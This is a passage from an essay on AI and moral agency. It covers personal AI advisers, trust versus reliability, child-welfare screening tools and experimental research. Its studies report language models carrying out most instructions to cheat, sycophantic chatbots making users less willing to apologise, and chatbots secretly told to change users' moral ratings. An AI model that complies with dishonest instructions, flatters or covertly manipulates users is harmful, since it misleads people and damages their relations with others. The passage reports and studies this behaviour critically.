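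Lara concedes that this could be unpleasant and will mainly suit people who already think life needs examining. He was writing when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Today's chatbots can easily hold such a conversation, and the harder problem is that many users would probably prefer a chatbot that just answered their question. The assistant may also be less neutral than its designers hope. *AI Moral Enhancement* notes that they want it to assess whether the user's judgement is ethically plausible, and it is hard to see how it could do that without some moral views.

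Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends an adviser tailored to its user. It would interview the guest, and perhaps look at her online records, to model both who she is now and who she wants to be. When she asks about the meat, it gives the advice most likely to bring her closer to the person she wants to be. The advice is its estimate of what she would tell herself if she were more like that person, not a claim to know what is right.

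Now suppose she replies that she doesn't want to be a vegetarian any more. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed her mind, or she may just be making excuses because the food smells good. Always believing her would help her abandon her values whenever they become inconvenient, but never believing her would keep her stuck with values she has outgrown. Lang proposes that they reason together, with her still deciding what to eat. The adviser might ask what has changed, and whether she has found the commitment too demanding before and kept to it anyway. The more sudden the change, the more explanation it would require before revising its model of her.

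An adviser that serves its user's values can serve bad ones. Lang gives the example of a sincere eugenicist and suggests that designers could exclude extreme views. He also hopes close questioning will tend to weaken bad values, but he offers no evidence that it does.

Matthieu Queloz objects in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) that the user and the AI adviser do not have equal power. The adviser could point out that the user felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and she might find that hard to resist. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that strong evidence should be hard to resist, and that thirty friends and relatives who remembered the same thing would carry similar weight. This is a good answer if the question is what she has valued until now, but a weaker one if it is what she should value from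 today, because anyone who changes her mind about something important will contradict a long record. Queloz also worries that such advisers could turn injustices into personal problems. A caseworker upset by an unfair rule might get help becoming more patient when she should have complained about the rule. Lang thinks this depends on what the caseworker aspires to.

### Better decisions or more practice

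Suppose a system makes fewer unjust decisions than people do. What loss of human practice could outweigh that?

The strongest argument for delegation is that other people can be harmed when someone insists on using his own judgment. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant, but defers to an AI system with a better record than his that has classified the tumour as benign. He doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Deferring could still be the better policy. Suppose he and the system disagree about a hundred tumours, and the system is right about eighty of them. Twenty patients get the wrong diagnosis if he always defers, and eighty do if he always insists on his own view. Sixty more patients would then be misdiagnosed so that he could exercise his own judgment,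 and it would be hard to justify this to any of them.

If a radiologist delegates a diagnosis to an AI system and the patient dies, someone can still answer to the family. Lang and colleagues, drawing partly on Kiener, propose that clinicians, hospitals and programmers volunteer to share responsibility for such deaths. But taking responsibility for the system's diagnoses would not maintain the radiologist's own diagnostic skill.

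One reason for people to keep practising moral judgement is that the AI system might fail after their skills have faded. Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, points out that Danaher's fear that AI will make people morally passive assumes that AI will otherwise be friendly or neutral. If it turned out to be neither, people would need the judgement they had stopped using.

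Some invented figures show what this insurance might be worth. An agency makes 12,000 decisions a year. Practised staff would decide 5% of them (600) unjustly, and a machine 1% (120). If the machine breaks down for a month, the staff have to make 1,000 decisions themselves. Practised staff would make 50 unjust ones, but staff who have decided almost nothing for years might make 300. The agency could keep its staff in practice by leaving them a tenth of the cases, which would add 48 unjust decisions a year. On these figures, the practice would prevent more unjust decisions than it adds if the machine fails for a month more often than about once every five years. The staff could instead practise on closed files, which would harm no applicants, but then they would not have to answer to anyone for what they decided.

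The figures also depend on somebody being able to tell which decisions are unjust. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Researchers then showed that there are several reasonable tests of fairness, and that a system generally cannot pass all of them. So two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the program or a judge had made fewer unjust decisions. Choosing between the tests takes moral judgement, and people who have stopped exercising theirs may choose badly, or not notice that there is a choice.

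Some defenders of algorithms think such programs help here, because programmers have to state a trade-off that judges can leave vague. Danaher agrees that they can help, but says designers should sometimes leave the trade-off opaque, since making it explicit adds to the burden of a tragic choice. Opacity might spare officials some distress, but it would also make it much harder for anyone to discover that the system was applying the wrong values. Officials would also find it harder to meet Danaher's own condition that they be confident the system takes the competing claims into account.

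Someone who cares mainly about outcomes could reasonably reply that a small group of trained reviewers can check a system's values, so an agency need not keep every caseworker in practice. Far fewer people would then have to learn on real applicants. But the reviewers would also need experience of the cases, and everyone else would need enough moral judgement to notice when the reviewers were wrong. If the system ran for decades without a serious failure, the argument for keeping human judgement as insurance would weaken. The agency would still need people who can judge the system's values, because views about fairness also change over decades, and someone would have to decide whether the system should change with them.

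## Whether trustworthy AI must be more than reliable

If an agency's system ran for decades without a serious failure, most people would call it trustworthy, but many philosophers would call it only reliable and say that trustworthiness requires something more. The difference matters to regulators because they can test a system's reliability, but most of what these philosophers would add concerns the people around the system, which no test of the software would reveal.

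### Relying and trusting

Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust" distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as accepting vulnerability to another person's "possible but not expected ill will", or to their lack of good will. Someone who tells a friend a secret gives him the power to hurt her and expects him not to use it, so he betrays her if he gives the secret away. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

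On this definition, it is hard to see how anyone could trust a machine. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) points out that an AI system, unlike a human clinician, has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, also considers other accounts of trust. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, one requires goodwill, another a commitment to the relationship, and a third, the "rational" account, ignores motives. Only the rational account could apply to a machine, and that kind of trust is hard to distinguish from reliance.

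### The case for reliability alone

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that moral trust in AI is misplaced and that people can use AI well without it. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. The tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score. If the score reaches a threshold, an investigation is mandatory. Otherwise, a staff screener decides, with the score as one consideration. A wrong score could lead her to leave a child in danger or to send investigators to a family that has done nothing wrong.

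Dorsch and Deroy say that a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons. This requires either feeling moved by a moral norm or understanding it as a norm, and they think today's AI does neither. But most of their argument would still hold if they were wrong about that. Suppose a morally perfect person replaced the tool and gave the screener a number. The screener still wouldn't know whether the number was right, because a good person doesn't necessarily know which facts predict abuse. She needs to know when to rely on the score and when to depart from it, which researchers call calibration.

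They think moral trust is most useful where there is no track record. Someone might let her partner cut her hair although he has never cut hair before, because she knows he will be careful, and his character makes up for his lack of experience. A screening tool can be tested on thousands of past cases, so in their view it doesn't need moral trust to make up for a missing track record.

They therefore propose giving the screener a second number that indicates how reliable the process behind the first one was. She should treat a score of 18 out of 20 differently if the tool is 80% confident than if it is 20% confident. They cite experiments in which such numbers helped people judge when to rely on a machine.

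One measure they suggest, the F1 score, would not do this job. It combines precision (P), the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, with recall (R), the share of cases it should have flagged that it did flag:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a tool flags 100 families, 80 correctly, and misses another 80 it should have flagged, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 score is about 0.62. These figures describe how the tool performs over a whole set of cases. They would be the same for every family, so the screener couldn't use them to decide which 18 to doubt. She needs an estimate for the case in front of her, which the statistical method behind the Allegheny tool can also produce.

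Reliability also depends on what the tool predicts. The Allegheny tool estimates how likely child welfare services are to be involved with a family in the long term, not whether a parent is hurting a child. Officials may stay involved with a family partly because they were already watching it, so a tool could predict involvement very well and still send investigators to the wrong homes. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems whose training data include known right answers, but for the Allegheny tool those "right answers" partly record what the agency did. Their limit also seems to exclude much of what an airline's AI agent does when it decides on compensation and replies to complaints, since there may be no agreed right answer to test it against.

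The second number is also meant for the screener. The parents didn't choose to rely on the tool and may not know it exists.

### Whether to change the label

Dorsch and Deroy think AI should be called "trustworthy" only where the word means more than "reliable". Some philosophers would replace "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" in public documents with words such as "reliable", "safe" and "explainable". They fear that if a tool labelled trustworthy fails, people will feel betrayed by the tool and overlook the company or agency behind it. Companies would also have a reason to make their products seem more human, since people tend to trust human-like machines more. Proponents admit that this argument is speculative, but changing a label takes little effort.

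The same philosophers suggest asking whether people are being trustworthy *about* AI. This concedes much to their opponents, because trustworthiness still matters, though it is now expected of people rather than the machine. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* notes that someone who calls a technology trustworthy may already be indirectly referring to the people and processes behind it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting!*, defend the term but distinguish it from trust between people. The EU's 2019 guidelines use the term to cover several things, including accountability, which only people and institutions can provide. If a regulator checks the same things under either label, the choice of label mainly affects what the public thinks she has checked.

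### Trustworthiness as attention to vulnerability

*The value of vulnerability for trustworthy AI* (*AI & Society*, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a disposition to recognise and address the vulnerabilities that dependence on AI creates. This seems less demanding than goodwill. Engineers could build a system that detects when a case is unlike any in its tests and passes it to a person, without the system having to care about anyone. So the objection that machines have no feelings doesn't defeat this account. Trustworthiness in this sense still requires more than reliability, because a tool that is right about 99 families in 100 may have no procedure for helping the family it gets wrong.

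*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI, distinguishes three kinds of vulnerability that such a disposition would have to cover. Everyone is vulnerable to illness and depends on care. Circumstances such as poverty, bereavement or unequal power can make a person more vulnerable. An intervention meant to reduce harm can also create a new vulnerability or worsen an old one, and the paper calls this kind pathogenic.

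Suppose a woman's former husband reports her to child welfare six times during a custody dispute. Allegheny's screeners know about such "retaliation reports", but according to Dorsch and Deroy, the tool tends to treat a case as more severe as allegations accumulate. A tool meant to protect children would then make a woman already vulnerable from the dispute more so, by treating her former husband's calls as evidence against her.

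Dorsch and Deroy could reply that engineers should train the tool to discount retaliation reports, which would make it more reliable. They would be right about this pattern, because the screeners have already noticed it. The two accounts differ more over patterns that nobody has noticed yet. Engineers can build in responses to known vulnerabilities, but finding new ones is largely the work of an organisation, because someone has to hear from families, realise that the tool is hurting some of them in a way its tests didn't measure, and have the authority to change it.

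Other writers also look beyond the AI system itself. In *The Legal Life of Trust*, Angel (2026) argues that treating trustworthiness as a property of the system makes it easier to standardise and audit, but plays down unequal power and vulnerability, which Angel considers defining features of trust. In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026) keep the word but apply it to a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental role.

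### Users and citizens

The political philosopher Russell Hardin thought that we can trust people who have their own reasons to look after our interests, such as wanting the relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest". Stamboliev (2026), in *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, applies the idea to citizens and argues that AI should count as trustworthy only if it demonstrably incorporates the interests of the people it affects, especially vulnerable groups.

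These people are often not the users. In *Trustworthiness of AI*, Stamboliev (2026) distinguishes users, who want convenient, robust and cheap systems, from citizens, who need protection from discrimination and exploitation. (Vulnerable people who are not citizens count too.) The user of the screening tool is the county, which could find the tool excellent even if it treats the mother badly. Stamboliev also asks whether everyone can equally bear the risk of trusting AI, however reliable it is. A family with a good lawyer may get through a mistaken investigation much more easily than a family without one.

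Taking everyone's interests into account is harder to define. A child in danger needs the county to investigate on slight evidence, while parents who have done nothing wrong need it to wait for stronger evidence. No threshold of evidence fully serves both, so someone has to choose one and defend it to the people it disadvantages.

Hardin's idea also requires less of people than it may seem to. The mother can't take her family to a different child welfare agency, so the county has little reason to fear losing her. A legislature could give the county another reason to protect her interests by making it compensate families for careless investigations. But like fines on a company, such payments could work without anyone at the county thinking about what they owed her.

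### The testimony gap

When the mother's lawyer asks why the county investigated her, the county will probably mention the score. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) ask whether a machine's output can be a reason to believe anything. They start from Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts a claim takes responsibility for it. Someone who says that an object is made entirely of copper is committed to agreeing that it conducts electricity, and must be ready to defend what she said. A two-year-old who says that the house is on fire, with no idea that he should leave, hasn't really asserted anything.

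The argument then runs as follows:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it.
2. A machine cannot be responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine cannot assert a claim, and its output is not testimony.
4. So unless a person vouches for the output, it gives nobody a reason for belief.

Brandom compares a person with a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor. But the parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that they aren't green, and it can't defend its squawk. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks.

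The last step of the argument is too strong. Someone might find an old thermometer and see over a year that it falls whenever the weather turns cold. When it falls again, she has a reason to put on a coat, even though nobody has vouched for the thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady would say that her belief that it is cold is then her own and that she is responsible for it. That seems right, but it means the reading did give her a reason. The better conclusion is that a machine's output can be evidence, as an instrument reading is, even if nobody vouches for it as a speaker vouches for what she says.

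This weaker conclusion still matters to the mother. If a social worker says that her child is at risk, the lawyer can point out who made the six calls, and the social worker has to explain herself or change her mind, neither of which the score can do. An official who answers "the machine said so" has given an excuse for believing the score but hasn't shown that it was right. Leaving the final act to a person doesn't help much either. Sparrow and Flenady note that autonomous weapons would be just as troubling if AI only supplied lists of targets and soldiers attacked them as a matter of routine.

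A person who vouches for a machine need not be able to explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that she has watched it work reliably over time and that her peers respect her judgement. They warn that it can be unjust to hold someone responsible for outputs she had no way of checking. They also think experts cannot settle every question about a machine's use. For example, if police rely on software to justify arrests in a community they have long over-policed, engineers can testify that the software works as intended, but whether its outputs justify the arrests depends partly on the history of policing there.

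### Certifying one screening tool

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026) argues that people disagree about what "trustworthy AI" means because they hold different worldviews, not because of a technical gap. A regulator still has to decide what to check. Suppose a county asks her to certify a tool like Allegheny's. She tests it on 10,000 old calls and finds that when it gives an 80% chance of later involvement, involvement follows about 80% of the time.

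If trustworthy means reliable, she has nearly finished. She should check that the tool is equally accurate for different groups of families, that screeners can see how confident it is, and that someone will repeat the tests as conditions change. She could then certify the tool even if nobody at the county could tell a mother why investigators had visited her.

On the vulnerability account, she would also ask what happens to families when the tool is wrong. She would look for retaliation reports in the old calls and ask who at the county could spot and correct the next such pattern. On Stamboliev's account, she would also talk to the parents and check the county's budget to see whether the county loses anything when it treats a family badly. The same software might then pass in one county and fail in another, so she would have to certify a particular county's use of the software rather than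 the software by itself.

Sparrow and Flenady count regulators among the people who might vouch for a machine, so the testimony gap changes the regulator's own position. By signing the certificate, she gives others a reason to rely on the tool, and she should be ready to defend or withdraw the certificate. But she has never heard of this mother and has vouched only for how the tool performs in general. Someone at the county has to vouch for the decision to investigate the mother, and that person must be able to look at the six calls and reject the score.

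None of these definitions gives a good reason to require moral agency of the machine. The reliability view doesn't explicitly require it of anyone, but it assumes that someone chose a sensible thing to predict and that the screener can tell when a score is wrong. That may be enough for a spam filter. But when an institution uses a system to investigate people or refuse them something they need, it owes them reasons, and only a person can give reasons and stand by them. The requirement to preserve moral agency therefore applies to the institution. The county needs people who can tell when the mother's lawyer is right and who have the authority to stop the investigation, though this doesn't mean every employee must exercise moral judgement all day.

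## What experiments show about AI use and moral judgement

Whether the county can keep people like that depends partly on how working with AI affects them. Researchers have begun to study this, mostly in short experiments. They have looked at what people do when a machine can cheat for them, how people see a quarrel after a chatbot has commented on it, and how well people work once they no longer have AI. The results give fairly good evidence that AI can change people's moral choices in the short term, but there is almost no evidence that years of using it make people worse at moral judgement.

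### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a game that psychologists have long used to measure honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two, and so on. They were free to misreport the rolls. Everyone saw the same ten, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported a six every time earned 60.

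In the first study, 597 people in the United States played. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. The others had a machine report for them, and the share who were honest depended on how they instructed it:

- **Writing rules.** The participant stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll. About 75% were honest.
- **Choosing training data.** She picked one of three sets of example reports, which were accurate, somewhat inflated or all sixes. About 50% were honest.
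- **Setting a goal.** She turned a dial with seven settings, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 15% were honest.

In a second study, 801 people played, and those in the machine conditions could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their results were almost the same.

The likely explanation is deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit states only a goal and leaves the machine to work out which rolls to misreport, whereas someone who writes "if the roll is two, report six" has to write down the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid lying partly because they don't want to think of themselves as liars, and that a vague instruction makes it easier to cheat without seeing themselves that way. This fits the finding that people cheated more when they had to spell out less, but the explanation is still an inference. The researchers asked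 participants many questions about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern, so they haven't shown that people who used the dial felt less guilty. Deniability also doesn't explain why people who wrote explicit rules cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

The 15% figure probably overstates the dial's effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose at random would have had about a 14% chance of counting as honest. Others may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. Köbis and colleagues also measured how far the reported numbers exceeded the real ones, and their main findings held. We can therefore safely conclude that the dial made people much less honest, but not that 85% of them were determined to cheat.

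Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language instead of with a dial. When 390 participants wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Köbis and colleagues repeated the test with a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with a 35% tax going to the Red Cross. On average, participants wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. So people don't seem to abandon their scruples just because the agent is a machine, and what they have to say to it affects their honesty much more.

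Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by complying. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) carried out roughly 95% of such instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting added to the end of the user's message. These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often. This doesn't affect the dial results, because the machines in that part of the research were simple programs, not language models.

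For moral agency, people's refusals may matter as much as the dial. Suppose a manager tells a clerk to falsify some figures and the clerk refuses. The clerk has exercised his moral judgement, and the manager has heard an objection from someone whose opinion she may care about. If she gives the job to a machine that complies, neither happens. If the machine refuses, the figures aren't falsified, but the clerk still gets no practice in moral judgement.

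### When delegation helps or makes little difference

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) found that delegation may sometimes make people more cooperative. Participants played in groups of six. Each player had 40 units of money and could put zero, two or four into a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reached 120 units, as it would if everyone always gave two, the players kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

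When people played for themselves, eight of 12 groups reached the target. When each player chose a ready-made program to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when players customised a program, seven of eight did. With so few groups, the difference could easily be luck. If delegation had no effect, the groups that delegated would still do at least this much better about one time in six.

If the effect is real, commitment would explain it. A player who has chosen a program in advance can't later give in to the temptation to keep her money, or stop giving because she is angry with another player. The machine may not be essential. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite earlier experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. People who only had to state beforehand what they would do in each situation showed the same improvement.

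These results are compatible with those from the die game. Players in the group game had a selfish reason to want the group to succeed, and a program helped them stick to a plan that served everyone. In the die game, participants could gain only unearned money by instructing the machine differently. Delegation seems to help people keep a good resolution and avoid looking closely at a bad one. But in the group game it replaced ten decisions with one, so even if it improved the outcome, it gave players less practice at making decisions.

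In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied how people treat someone whose decisions a machine is making. In their main experiment, 2,905 participants played five short games in pairs. ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the players, who still received the money. Participants trusted their partner 74% of the time when the partner was deciding and 62% when ChatGPT was. In a game where each player could cooperate or take advantage of the other, they cooperated 56% of the time with a human decision-maker and 49% with ChatGPT.

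Participants treated the other player somewhat worse when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for that player, even though the player had just as much to lose. They behaved normally when they knew only that the player might be using ChatGPT. Their concern did not differ significantly between players who had chosen to delegate and players whose decision was given to ChatGPT by a random draw, so they were not simply punishing people for delegating. The effect is small and comes from games between strangers, but it bears on Vallor and Vierkant's argument because it suggests that a machine between two people can reduce each one's consideration for the other.

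Onlookers seem to have less trouble deciding whom to blame. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) recruited 633 people in the United States to evaluate others who had chosen between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offsetting platform. Some of the people being evaluated had first read advice from a person or from GPT-4. Evaluators could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each person, and each point spent took three from that person.

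Evaluators used an average of 5.4 points to punish people who had been selfish without any advice, and 4.3 to punish those who had followed advice to be selfish. The average was 4.3 whether the advice came from a human or an AI, so following AI advice was a partial excuse, but no better than following human advice. Evaluators also held the selfish person more responsible when the adviser was an AI, although the researchers treat that finding as exploratory. These results support philosophers such as Köhler, who think people already know whom to hold responsible when a person uses AI as an instrument. But in this experiment one identifiable person made the final choice. An eligibility system built by one organisation and run by another would be a much harder test of that view.

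### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask AI about their own conduct. A man who has quarrelled with his sister might describe the quarrel to a chatbot before he decides whether to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when the chatbot flatters him. (Researchers call this tendency to agree with users too readily sycophancy.)

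Across 11 models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship.

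| Experiment | Belief in being right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the AI's tone | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received flattery with people who received criticism. In the live chat, willingness to repair differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

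Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring answerability, since apologising and putting things right are a large part of answering to someone. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which suggests how flattery interferes with answerability. In McGeer's account of blame, a wrongdoer learns by hearing what he has done to somebody else. Someone who goes to a chatbot first may have a defence ready before he hears from the person he wronged.

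The experiments have important limits. They had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as supportive. So flattery may have made people less willing to apologise, or criticism may have made them more willing, or both. If criticism caused much of the difference, an AI adviser that sometimes disagrees with people could improve their conduct. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to feel surer of themselves. Nearly all the measures record what people said they would do after a single conversation, and all the participants lived in the United States.

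Participants who thought a flattering reply came from a person were influenced as much as those who thought it came from an AI. A loyal friend who always takes one's side could presumably do the same damage, but a friend isn't always available, can lose patience, and may know the other person in the dispute. Participants also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again, so a company that trains its models to please users has little commercial reason to stop. Cheng and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that sycophancy has been declining from one generation of models to the next but has not disappeared.

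### Persuasion by a machine

A chatbot can change someone's mind about a moral question without harming her moral agency, because moral agency includes responding to reasons. It would be more worrying if people accepted a chatbot's moral judgements because it sounded authoritative, or without noticing that their views had changed.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 165 participants in Russia. The participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Some answered on a video call with six people who were secretly working for the researchers. On 12 of the dilemmas, all six gave an answer that went against common moral opinion. Other participants heard the same kind of answer from what they believed was an AI system but was actually a researcher playing recordings of a synthetic voice. In one version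 the supposed AI gave only its answer, and in another it added a sentence or two of justification, such as a reference to minimising harm.

The AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the human group did. The AI that gave none had significantly less influence, and in interviews some participants dismissed it as soulless or badly trained. In the human group, 56% of the answers people gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote down privately, which suggests that many people were going along with the group to avoid standing out. With the AI that gave reasons, only 2.6% differed. Venerina and colleagues conclude that these participants had really changed their minds.

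That may be right, but the comparison is uneven. The human group gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons from an AI are more persuasive than the same reasons from a person. The conformity score is also hard to interpret, because it treats closeness to the reference answers as a sign of conformity, even though the paper says those answers came from participants who had faced no pressure. And the machine played recordings, so the experiment can't show how people respond to one that argues back.

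In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Participants rated the acts again straight afterwards, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

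When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, as it did with only 26 of the participants who completed the study, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

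The ratings might have moved in the direction the chatbot argued for even without its influence. The chatbot always argued for leniency when a rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness when it was below. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has talked to them in between. The comparison acts don't fully rule this out, because their average rating was already near the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that they say exclude this explanation, but a larger study should test it directly by sometimes having the chatbot argue for ratings further from the middle.

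Teng and colleagues also infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This doesn't follow, since someone can notice an attempt to influence her without finding the chatbot unusually convincing. The bigger limitation is that the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The experiment shows what a company or government could do with a chatbot, but is weaker evidence of how an ordinary one affects its users.

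Neither study tested whether people could defend their new opinions, an ability that matters a good deal for moral agency. A woman who now thinks the manager's favouritism is less serious may have learned something if she can explain why. If she can only repeat that the chatbot made a good point, she is less able to answer anyone who lost a promotion because of the favouritism.

### A million and a half conversations

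*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used AI models to sort the conversations, so that no person had to read them, and checked a sample of the models' ratings against human ones.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might lead a user to believe something false, make value judgements that weren't really her own, or act against her values. They mostly measured the potential for these outcomes, not whether they happened. They compared the situation to a visit to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her illness. The doctor could therefore mislead her, but most patients come to no harm. Similarly, a user who tells Claude that she trusts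 only its ethical guidance is in a risky position, even if the guidance is excellent.

Severe potential was rare, appearing in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the worst cases, users repeatedly asked Claude whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted its verdicts with little sign of thinking for themselves.

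The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In another 0.018%, or about 270, users seemed to have acted against their values. Some had sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to say they regretted it and it hadn't sounded like them.

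The study found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The method could detect a case only if the user recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually taken on another's values is unlikely to do that, and a user who realises it months later might tell someone other than Claude.

Even perfect detection of disempowerment would not settle the question about moral skill. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a situation, not by what she is still able to do. A user who lets Claude write a dishonest letter would count as disempowered on their definition, even if she could have written an honest one herself. A user who gets excellent advice every day for ten years and never acts against her values might not count until the advice stopped, even if she had slowly lost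 the ability to manage without it.

Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more positively than average. Anthropic adds that ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high when users had acted on false beliefs. So a company can't rely on user satisfaction to reveal problems. The share of conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025 among those that users chose to rate. The researchers don't know why, and a change in who gives ratings could explain it.

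### Doctors and students without AI

The evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of work. The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out these growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, when the doctors worked without the system, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of 795 procedures during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 during the three months after.

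A fall of six percentage points would matter a great deal to patients. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have been healthier, or something else may have changed at the centres between the two periods. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might have become less attentive because they were used to a machine alerting them. If so, they might recover after a few weeks without it.

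*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) offers stronger evidence about cause because it reports randomised trials, with 1,222 participants. People did better at tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension while they had help from AI. Without it, they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers. Giving up sooner isn't the same as losing an ability, but someone who does it often will get less practice. The same could be true of a caseworker with a difficult file, though nobody has tested that.

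These findings apply to moral skill only by analogy. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was the dangerous kind, and a maths problem has a right answer, so researchers can count mistakes. Mistakes are harder to count when a caseworker decides whether an applicant deserves an exception. Moral skill also involves caring about the applicant and being willing to face her afterwards, which have no obvious equivalent in maths.

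Moral skill might be more durable than these other skills because people have so many chances to use it outside work. Doctors practise colonoscopy only at work, but a caseworker whose job has become automatic still faces moral decisions involving her children, neighbours and friends. That practice may carry over to her job only partly, since being a considerate neighbour doesn't teach her what a frightened applicant might leave off a form.

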